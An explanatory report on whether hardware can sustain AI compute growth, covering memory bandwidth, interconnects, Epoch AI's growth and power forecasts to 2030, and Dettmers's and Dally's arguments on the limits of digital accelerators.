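# Hardware Limits on AI Scaling: High-Bandwidth Memory, Optical Links and Alternatives to Digital Accelerators

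## How AI chips, memory and links work together, and how fast AI computing has grown

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are the best known. A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights. Training or running the network takes trillions of multiplications of these weights by other numbers, and accelerators do many of them in parallel. Accelerators need memory to store the numbers and, because the largest models do not fit on one chip, links to carry results to other chips.

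AI developers have increased the computing used for their leading models several-fold a year for more than a decade. Whether hardware can sustain that growth depends on arithmetic, memory and links together, because a shortfall in any one leaves the others idle.

### The path of one multiplication

When a language model runs on a B300, an Nvidia accelerator on sale since 2025, its weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, a dense kind of memory, and a B300 has 288 gigabytes of it. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI computing. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most HBM and ship it to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading accelerators. TSMC joins the memory and processor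 in one package.

The weight first crosses short wires from HBM into SRAM, a faster but bulkier memory on the processor. Even a large processor has room for only hundreds of megabytes of SRAM, so it has to reload most weights from HBM each time the model needs them. The weight then goes from SRAM to an arithmetic unit, which multiplies it by an input value and adds the product to a running sum. The multiplication and the addition each count as one floating-point operation (FLOP).

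If other chips hold other parts of the same table, the sum is only a partial result, and the chips have to exchange their results. They do this first over scale-up links, which join chips so tightly that they act almost as one machine. In the racks that Epoch AI took as typical for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, these links join 72 chips, and each chip can send about 900 gigabytes per second to the others. Scale-out links then join the racks into a cluster, at about 100 gigabytes per second per chip. HBM delivers around 8,000 gigabytes per second, so scale-up links are roughly nine times slower than HBM, and scale-out links are roughly nine times slower again.

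Moving a number also takes more energy than multiplying it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for one 64-bit read from off-chip DRAM and a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Those figures are for 45-nanometre-class chips, which are many generations old, and HBM's short wires use less energy than the long ones to ordinary DRAM. The ratio on a B300 is probably much smaller, though the memory read still takes more energy than the arithmetic.

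### Training, prefill and decode

Training sets the weights. The chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, adjust every weight slightly and repeat with new text. Each token (a word or part of one) takes about six FLOP per weight, two for the prediction and four for working out the adjustment. Meta trained its open model Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the model's training compute. A single training step covers millions of tokens, so the chips use each weight they read from memory in many multiplications. But the steps must run in order, and adding chips can't remove the delay between them.

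Serving, or running the finished model for users, has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the whole input at once and, as in training, use each weight many times each time they fetch it from memory. In decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch the weights again for every token. They also have to fetch the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token.

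According to Epoch AI's chip-sales data, a B300 has a peak rate of about 5,000 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) on 8-bit numbers. Its memory can deliver about 8 trillion bytes per second, a rate called memory bandwidth. The chip can therefore do about 625 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Engineers compare this threshold with a workload's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte fetched. In the standard "roofline" model, which Patel and Singh use throughout their survey, the achievable speed is either the peak rate or bandwidth times arithmetic intensity, whichever is smaller. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of any workload whose arithmetic intensity is below the threshold.

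If one B300 serves Llama 3 70B to a single user, with each weight stored in one byte, reading the 70 gigabytes of weights takes almost 9 milliseconds per token. This delay, called the token's latency, limits output to about 114 tokens per second. The chip does two operations per byte when it could do 625, so its utilization (the share of peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves) is about 0.3%. Estimates for large training runs commonly assume around 40%.

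Serving more users at once is more efficient because the chip can read the weights once and produce a token for each user. In this example, arithmetic and memory are balanced when the chip handles about 310 requests together, a number called the batch size. But every user needs a separate KV cache. By Patel and Singh's figures, the cache for this model takes 1.3 gigabytes for a text of 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of 128,000. A B300 has 218 gigabytes left after storing the weights, enough for about 160 short texts or five long ones. Memory therefore fills up well before the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. Storing the cache in fewer bits makes room for more users, but the chip must still read each user's cache at every step, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount of cache it reads per user.

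Spreading the model over several chips provides more memory and cuts latency, because each chip reads only its share of the weights. With eight chips, reading the weights takes 1.1 milliseconds per token. But the chips must also exchange partial results in each of the model's 80 layers. If they do so twice per layer and each exchange takes, say, 5 microseconds, the exchanges add 0.8 milliseconds per token. Adding chips shortens the reading but not the exchanges, so the links soon matter as much as the memory.

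### Four growth rates

Analysts usually count computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI takes to be 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. A B300 chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has published growth rates for several quantities, and people often quote one as if it were another.

| Quantity | What it counts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
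|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Total FLOP spent on one model | About 5x since 2020 | 5 months |
| Installed capacity | Peak FLOP/s of all AI chips in existence | About 3x in 2025 | 7 to 8 months |
| Capacity added each quarter | Peak FLOP/s of the chips sold in that quarter | About 2.5x since 2024 | 9 months |
| Largest single data centre | Peak FLOP/s at one site | About 3.3x since August 2024 | 7 months |

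The first of these has a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings, and covers only the largest language models of their time. Across all "notable" models, a wider group, the figure is about 4.3x since 2010.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. Installed capacity tripled during 2025, while the capacity being added grew 2.7x. When growth in additions slows, growth in installed capacity slows after a delay. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, installed capacity will grow a little under 2.7x this year, and its annual growth will then move towards 2.5x if additions keep growing at that rate.

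Early in 2026, Epoch AI published a higher figure for chips, 3.3x a year. It described this as the growth of total computing capacity, but calculated it by fitting a line to the amount sold in each quarter since 2022. The figure therefore measured growth in new capacity, as the later 2.5x does. The two differ mainly because they cover different periods. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate leaves that year out. One year at 6x followed by two at 2.5x averages 3.35x, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. The older fit also lacked data before 2024 for every designer except Nvidia and Google, which would push the rate up slightly, though Epoch AI thought the effect was minimal.

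The flow may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin, which had no recorded sales by July. Google's TPU chips showed no lull. *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, estimates that the computing power of TPUs shipped through the chip company Broadcom doubles between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones.

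The record for a single data centre, which is measured separately, also grows 3.3x a year. It rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, at the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, to 760,000 in May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus. The trend rests on ten data points. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, most of the results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x. Growth at single sites also comes in jumps. Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 and no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027, when several bigger ones are due. In November Epoch AI's *AI chips* still listed Colossus 2 as the largest in the world.

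All three capacity figures count peak arithmetic, which is a poor guide to decode performance. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that rates chips for serving by their memory and links as well as their FLOP/s. Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6x in a year on this index, compared with 2.6x for 8-bit arithmetic. As for demand, Fortune (2025) reported that Amin Vahdat, who leads AI infrastructure at Google, told staff in November 2025 that the company had to double its serving capacity every six months, or 4x a year, and reach "the next 1000x in four to five years." This target is for one company's serving capacity and does not cover training.

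### The largest known training run

The highest estimate of training compute on record is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The figure comes from Epoch AI's database, through the research-data publisher Our World in Data. It includes fine-tuning as well as the main training, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains. Operations count equally regardless of numerical precision, so one on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

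The previous record was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 after a training run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record grew 1.9x in the fourteen months between the two, whereas a trend of 5x a year would have given about 6.5x. The trend may still hold, because about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models. Anthropic's limited disclosures do suggest that good models no longer require record runs. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A reply noted that the largest ones, such as Mythos, could still have used more.

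The largest training run, whatever its true size, is small compared with the computing capacity that now exists. At 40% utilization on 8-bit numbers, a run of GPT-6 Astra's size would occupy about 150,000 H100-equivalents for three months, or one seventh of Colossus 2. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gave a similar estimate of at least 200,000 GPUs for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and added that OpenAI also needs its chips for serving and for experiments. The size of the largest data centre is therefore a poor guide to the size of the largest run.

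### Which rate, and until when

Training compute has grown faster than installed capacity, partly because training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If that third is a share of the growth on a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for 1.7x of the 5x annual growth, leaving about 2.9x for everything else. Runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a model that takes years to train is out of date when it is finished.

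Leading AI companies also increased their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their computing every year while the total triples, so they hold about 80% within five years. After that, their computing could grow little faster than the total. Continuing to quadruple it would require the world's spending on AI hardware to more than double every year, from a level that may already be $1 trillion in 2027.

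Whether hardware can keep up depends on which growth rate it has to sustain, and until when. Most of the argument concerns the years to about 2030, when the choice of rate makes a great difference. At 5x a year, the largest run of September 2030 would take about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On the same assumptions as before, it would occupy some 95 million H100-equivalents for three months, nearly five times everything sold up to the end of 2025. At 2.5x a year, it would take less than 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP and occupy about 6 million H100-equivalents for the same period. Someone who expects hardware to sustain 2.5x but not 5x could fairly say either that growth will continue or that it will slow sharply. Growth has come partly from better chips and partly from buying more of them, and people who disagree about the future often disagree about how much more each can contribute.

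Five views of that future have serious support:

- Chips of the existing kind, improved with each generation and produced in larger numbers, can sustain the growth to about 2030.
- Digital accelerators have little improvement left in them, so most further growth will have to come from more chips, more power and more money.
- Memory is the main limit, because arithmetic units already stand idle for want of data and HBM is both slow to improve and hard to get.
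- Light should replace copper between chips, since copper carries fast signals only over short distances and takes more power as speeds rise.
- AI needs a different kind of processor, one that computes with analogue currents, light or brain-like circuits in place of conventional digital logic.

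## The view that existing chip designs can sustain growth to about 2030

People who hold this view think AI computing can keep growing until about 2030 without a new kind of chip. They base this on the power supply, packaging lines and memory production that companies already plan, and assume that each chip generation will improve on the last by about the usual amount. Epoch AI made the fullest case in August 2024 in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, where it examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year. Six more years of growth at that rate, from about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would lead to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI concluded was likely feasible by 2030. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

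### Four ceilings

Epoch AI considered four constraints that might stop the growth and estimated the largest training run each would allow in 2030 if the others posed no problem. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one developer |
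| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, counting images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Delays between steps that must run in order |

Power has the lowest ceiling and chip production the next lowest, so these two mostly determine the result. The estimate for data is the least certain and spans more than three orders of magnitude.

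### How much power a run needs, and how much it could get

To estimate the power a run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100 chips. Including servers and cooling, that run needed about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs. Chips would become 4x more efficient, improving by 28% a year. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which would halve the power again. Runs would also last 3x longer, spreading the work over more time. Together these changes give a 24-fold reduction, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

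US data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 at 15% growth a year. Epoch AI expected other uses to take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company might hold a third of that and commit 80% of its share to one training run, which comes to 8 GW. This is only slightly more than the 6 GW needed, and uncertainty in the growth rates widens the estimate to a range of 2 to 45 GW. A run of this size would probably also have to be split between data centres in different regions.

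The estimate is conservative about power, because Epoch AI assumed no new supply beyond what utilities and independent analysts were already forecasting. It calculated that paying for their own gas plants and fuel would add about 40% to developers' chip costs by 2030, which looks affordable. The grid is a harder problem, because new transmission lines typically take about ten years and US power projects were waiting five years on average for a connection.

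### How many chips the factories could make

Epoch AI found that the slowest steps in chip production were HBM and CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process. Making the processors themselves was less of a limit, because the 2 million H100s that analysts expected in 2024 would take only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of silicon. Epoch AI used suppliers' plans for HBM and CoWoS to project that output of AI processor dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that the performance of new chips would improve by 44% a year.

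Chips also accumulate, since one bought in 2027 can still work in 2030. Epoch AI assumed that a single training run could use between 16% and 40% of the world's stock for two to nine months. Its median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The target of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 16 million running at 40% utilization for six months. That is still close to the roughly 20 million the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

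### More of the same

The sequel, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, treats continued growth as the default forecast and no longer just a possibility. Epoch AI expected training the largest models of 2030 to take about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 GW, because a trend that had held since 2010 should continue unless something specific stops it. It judged that the most likely causes of a slowdown were a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy, and that investment was the largest uncertainty. It also acknowledged that training runs beyond a few gigawatts might be too hard to organise by 2030.

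The forecast doesn't depend on a major advance in chip design because better chips have contributed the least to past growth. According to Epoch AI, most of the increase in training compute since 2018 came from using more chips at once, and longer training runs contributed the second most. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario of very fast AI progress, also expects more growth from making chips than from improving them. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing will grow 2.25x a year to the end of 2027, with 1.65x from making more chips and 1.35x from making them better.

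Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to keep growing faster than the stock of chips, because these runs used only about 2.5% of installed capacity and could take a larger share. If runs grow 4.5x a year and the stock grows 2.3x, that share would reach 25% in about three and a half years.

Vendors' published plans fit the premise of steady improvement. In March 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. TSMC plans to expand capacity for its most advanced processors by 70% a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. It also plans to offer packages with 24 stacks of HBM in 2029, compared with eight in a B300. These plans don't commit anyone to a volume or a price, but Nvidia has kept its first date. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Rubin had started shipping.

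### What 2025 and 2026 brought

Chip output has exceeded the expectations of 2024. Analysts forecast that 1.5 to 2 million H100s would ship that year, but Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million, including the H200, which has the same processor with more memory. The 2024 projection implied that the computing power added each year would grow 1.9x to 2.9x annually, accounting for better chips, and it has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The median projection of 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run implies a world stock of nearly 400 million. To reach that by the end of 2030, the stock would need to grow only 1.8x a year from 20 million at the end of 2025, and it tripled in 2025.

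Packaging did even better, with capacity roughly doubling each year, at the top of the range that Epoch AI had allowed. In 2024 TSMC was aiming for 33,000 to 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month by year-end and 60% annual growth for the next two years, which would give 85,000 to 90,000 by the end of 2026. By October 2024, TrendForce (2024), a Taiwanese market-research firm, was reporting industry estimates of 100,000 to 120,000. Its more recent figure, which the newsletter techsoda cites in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, is 120,000 to 140,000.

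Demand grew with it, so supply of CoWoS still fell about 20% short early in 2026, and TrendForce expected a gap of 10% at the end of the year. Epoch AI had identified the right bottlenecks, since its later analysis of AI chip supply in 2025 found that packaging and HBM were again the main limits. HBM has since become the tighter of the two, and processors may be the next bottleneck. AI companies have so far been able to outbid makers of phones and PCs for advanced wafers, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* warns that this will get harder as Rubin and its rivals move to TSMC's 3-nanometre lines and need a larger share of them.

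Power capacity for AI has also grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. In 2024 it projected that US AI data centres would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, which implies about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips sold by about then would draw over 10 GW before counting servers and cooling, which can more than double the figure. By Epoch AI's count of chip imports, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. Even allowing for chips not yet installed, US capacity was probably around twice the projected level.

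Single sites are also ahead of the forecast. The Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of power, according to Epoch AI, which is already within the range forecast for 2030. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and the company expects more than 10 GW in 2027, though for all its work rather than a single training run.

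The assumptions about how developers would use this capacity have held up less well. Training runs were expected to become three times longer, but by the time *AI in 2030* was published, reports suggested that leading developers had settled on about two months. If runs stay as short as Llama's 72 days, the power requirement rises from 6 GW to 17 GW. Faster efficiency gains could offset part of that increase. In *Scaling Intelligence*, a paper with the electricity-industry institute EPRI, Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading chips had been improving by 40% a year, not 28%, and at that rate the requirement falls from 17 GW to 9 GW. *Scaling Intelligence* forecasts that the largest runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. It didn't model whether anyone could supply that much power, and said that the upper end in particular might not be feasible.

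Developers also devote less of their computing to training than Epoch AI assumed. For its 8 GW estimate, Epoch AI assumed that a company would put 80% of its AI capacity into one run. In figures it later collected, large developers used 60% to 80% of their computing to serve users. A company could still clear most of its chips for a few months, but it would have to turn away paying customers.

The record for training compute is nonetheless close to the 2024 trend. Growth of 4.1x a year from Llama 3.1 405B gives about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record has grown slowly since 2025 because Grok 4 was far above the trend that year. It now has to grow about 3.5x a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

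### Who would pay for it

The strongest objection is that a feasible run may be neither affordable nor likely. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated what suppliers could deliver, but explicitly left open whether anyone would order it. It put the hardware for a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at about $200 billion. Spending has since risen so far that the largest cloud companies may not be able to fund much more from their own earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Epoch AI's newsletter had argued in May that the growth in leading developers' computing "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon."

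The forecasters reply that revenue can grow along with the spending. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers' revenue was growing 2x to 3x a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Investors could commit money in rounds, each after seeing evidence from the one before. A cluster also trains several models and then serves users, so the cost of any one model is in the billions. Employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year for labour, so AI that could do even a small part of that work would justify trillions in investment.

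Events in 2026 support this reply for the next year or two. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. It also concluded, in an August case study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But revenue in 2026 is weak evidence about 2029, when the same growth rates would require sums that only a much larger AI industry could earn.

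Even developers with the money might prefer other uses for the chips. According to Transformer, very large runs became rare after GPT-4.5 because companies had run short of GPUs and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing into performance. New data centres solve the GPU shortage, but they don't make a giant run the best use of the chips.

Another objection from within Epoch AI is that larger clusters take longer to plan and build, so a company has to commit its money earlier, with less evidence that the investment will pay off. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds a year to the lead time, which would move the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The delay affects a developer's total computing before it affects its largest training run, so training compute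 could still grow 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave training a larger share of their chips.

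## The view that digital accelerators have little improvement left

Better chips have supplied part of the growth in AI computing, but some people think these chips have little improvement left. Tim Dettmers made the best-known case for this view in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025). Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, works at the Allen Institute for AI and is known for getting language models to run on numbers with fewer bits. He argues that AGI, meaning AI that can do everything people can, will not happen, and much of his argument concerns hardware.

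### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers starts from the fact that a processor has to bring data together from different places before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make the combining more efficient, but the data still have to travel. He notes that a chip's caches all use the same memory technology, SRAM, but the larger ones are slower because they are further from the arithmetic units. He wrote that a designer could easily fit 10¹⁹ operations per second on one chip, but that no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

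He then argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, Nvidia has relied on features it can add only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (units that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction), HBM, a unit for copying data, 8-bit numbers and then 4-bit numbers. His research identified the best low-precision formats, and he expects any further change to trade memory for speed or speed for memory. In his view, the remaining improvements are faster HBM, better packaging and better-organised racks, and he thinks the gains from racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

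The last step in the argument is that, without better GPUs, spending has to grow exponentially for AI models to keep improving steadily. Each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the one before. While GPUs were improving exponentially, developers could pay for this with roughly steady increases in spending. Dettmers concluded in December 2025 that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", after which further growth would be physically infeasible.

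The 2018 date is the weakest part of the argument. Dettmers gave no prices to support it, and Nvidia had introduced both 16-bit arithmetic and Tensor Cores by 2017. Nvidia's V100, released that year, does 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100 of 2022 does 989 trillion in the same format, on a die of about the same size. That is 8x the speed for 2.3x the power, or 3.4x as many operations per joule. The H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, roughly three times the V100's price when new, so performance per dollar rose about 2.6x. It therefore didn't peak in 2018, though the growth was slow by the industry's historical standards.

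### Why smaller transistors save less energy than they used to

Dettmers has better support from the physics of transistors. Switching a transistor means charging or discharging a small capacitance, C, which takes energy proportional to CV², where V is the supply voltage. Until about 2005, manufacturers reduced both in each generation. Cutting each by 30%, along with the transistor's dimensions, reduced the energy per switch to about a third. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area and switched faster, while the chip's power stayed about the same. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

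Shrinking transistors saves less energy than it once did because supply voltages could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To keep a chip fast at a lower supply voltage, designers also have to lower the threshold voltage at which its transistors turn on, and every 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold multiplies the leakage by up to ten. Supply voltages have settled at around 0.7 volts, so a 30% shrink now saves about 30% of the energy, down from two thirds. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as Sarah Constantin notes in *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 essay on the end of Moore's law. The cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has risen since.

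Wires have improved even less. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, found that the capacitance of on-chip wires stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Narrower wires don't help much, because they have more resistance and carry signals more slowly. The energy to send a bit therefore depends mainly on distance, and rises in proportion to it. Dettmers wrote that the difficulty of moving data rises with the square of the distance, which is true of the delay on a bare wire but not of the energy.

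In a lecture published in June 2026 as part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compared the company's chips from 2012 with its recent ones. The spacing of the wires shrank by slightly less than 3x, although the names of the manufacturing processes, 28 and 4 nanometres, suggest a sevenfold shrink. The better processes improved performance per watt by only 3x, which is less than 10% a year.

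SRAM, which stores each bit in a cell of six transistors, has almost stopped shrinking. TSMC's densest cell covered 0.027 square micrometres in its 7-nanometre process and 0.021 in its 5-nanometre process. In N3E, the main version of its 3-nanometre process, the cell still covers 0.021, although logic is about 1.6 times as dense as in the 5-nanometre process. Logic keeps shrinking partly because designers find ways to build each gate from fewer or more tightly packed parts, but they applied most of those methods to SRAM cells long ago. SRAM cells also need closely matched transistors. Random differences between neighbouring transistors grow as the transistors get smaller, and a chip with billions of cells will contain even very rare mismatches.

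A designer who wants more SRAM therefore has to give it more of the chip. Dettmers calls the area left for arithmetic trivial, which is an exaggeration for chips designed for AI. On Google's TPU v2, from 2017, memory took 44% of the silicon and arithmetic 39%.

### Gains that chip designers can make only once

If better manufacturing gave only 3x, most of the improvement since 2012 must have come from elsewhere. Dally breaks down a gain of about 5,000x in the peak speed of one Nvidia GPU as follows:

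| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number, from 32 down to 4 | 32x |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic each | 12.5x |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3x |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2x |
| Two dies in place of one | 2x |

Most of these fit Dettmers's description. In 2012, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs took about 20 times as much energy as the single multiply-and-add it performed. Tensor Cores do 128 or more operations per instruction, and the overhead is now about 11%. Removing the remaining overhead would save only about a tenth of the energy.

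Lower precision saved so much energy because multiplication works like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. It only halves the energy needed to move a number, which is proportional to the number of bits sent.

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so Nvidia needed two further techniques to keep models accurate. It gives each block of 16 numbers an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the average storage to 4.5 bits per number. It also narrows the range that the 16 values cover, which rounds a few extreme numbers heavily but leaves finer steps for the many small ones. According to Dally, this makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

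Number formats can be halved only twice more, from four bits to one. Dally nonetheless expects future GPUs to use formats with well under four bits, and noted that some codes store a value in less than one bit on average. Such codes save memory and data movement, though a chip would still have to decode the values before multiplying them. He conceded that the easy steps were over and that new manufacturing processes brought diminishing returns, but said "there's still room for a bunch of doublings." In 2024 he had forecast about another 10x in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and data movement. Nvidia sells these chips, so his forecast is less persuasive than his account of past gains, in which he plays down the contribution of new manufacturing processes.

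### One generation, taken apart

Much of the advertised gain from Nvidia's H100 to its B200, announced in 2024, comes from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) plots the H100 at 4,000 trillion operations per second and the B200 at 20,000 trillion, a fivefold gain. The axis is labelled in 8-bit operations, but the B200's figure is for 4-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the B200 reaches 10,000 trillion, a more modest gain of 2.5 times. All these figures assume that half the weights are zeros, which the chips can skip. Without that assumption, every figure would halve and the ratios would stay the same.

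The B200 also has two full-size dies, while the H100 has one. The H100 draws 700 watts, according to Dally, and the version of the B200 that reaches these speeds draws up to 1,200.

| B200 compared with H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Advertised peak speed | 5x |
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers on both | 2.5x |
| 8-bit speed per unit of silicon area | 1.25x |
| Power | 1.7x |
| 8-bit operations per joule | about 1.5x |

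Nvidia's own accounting gives nearly the same split. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), which ended with the H100, attributed 16x to number formats and 2.5x to manufacturing. Adding the B200 raised these to 32x and 3x and added the 2x from a second die. Together, the two increases and the second die multiply to 4.8x.

An improvement of 1.5x per joule in two years is about 20% a year, so Dettmers's claim that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully" is too strong. But another 5x gain in the next generation would require another change of number format and another doubling of silicon.

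### How far chips are from the physical limits

The Landauer limit is the least heat a computer can release when it erases one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, about 250 million times the limit. The comparison is a little unfair, because one operation involves many bits and real circuits need a margin against random errors.

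Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic limit for CMOS, the kind of circuit in nearly all digital chips. They added up the least energy that an operation on 4-bit numbers could need for its transistors and for its wires:

- **Transistors.** A reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit or more, so they allowed between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. Allowing for control circuits as well, they assumed 30 to 3,000 switches.
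- **Wires.** They assumed one wire per switch, 12.5 to 190 nanometres long, with a capacitance somewhere between today's value and a tenth of it. For the supply voltage they took 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but circuits that close to it would make too many errors.

They left out leakage, which they calculated would be negligible in most cases. They drew values at random from these ranges many times, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. They then divided by 16 to convert from 4-bit to 16-bit numbers, since the energy of multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is about 207 times the H100's efficiency, with one standard deviation spanning roughly 40 to 1,000 times.

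This rules out the idea that digital logic has reached a limit set by physics. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI found for leading chips, a 207-fold improvement would take about 16 years, though part of that 40% may have come from lower precision, which the 207-fold figure excludes. At the rate that Dally attributes to manufacturing alone, it would take 58 years. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite also projects slow progress, with the spacing between transistor gates shrinking only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

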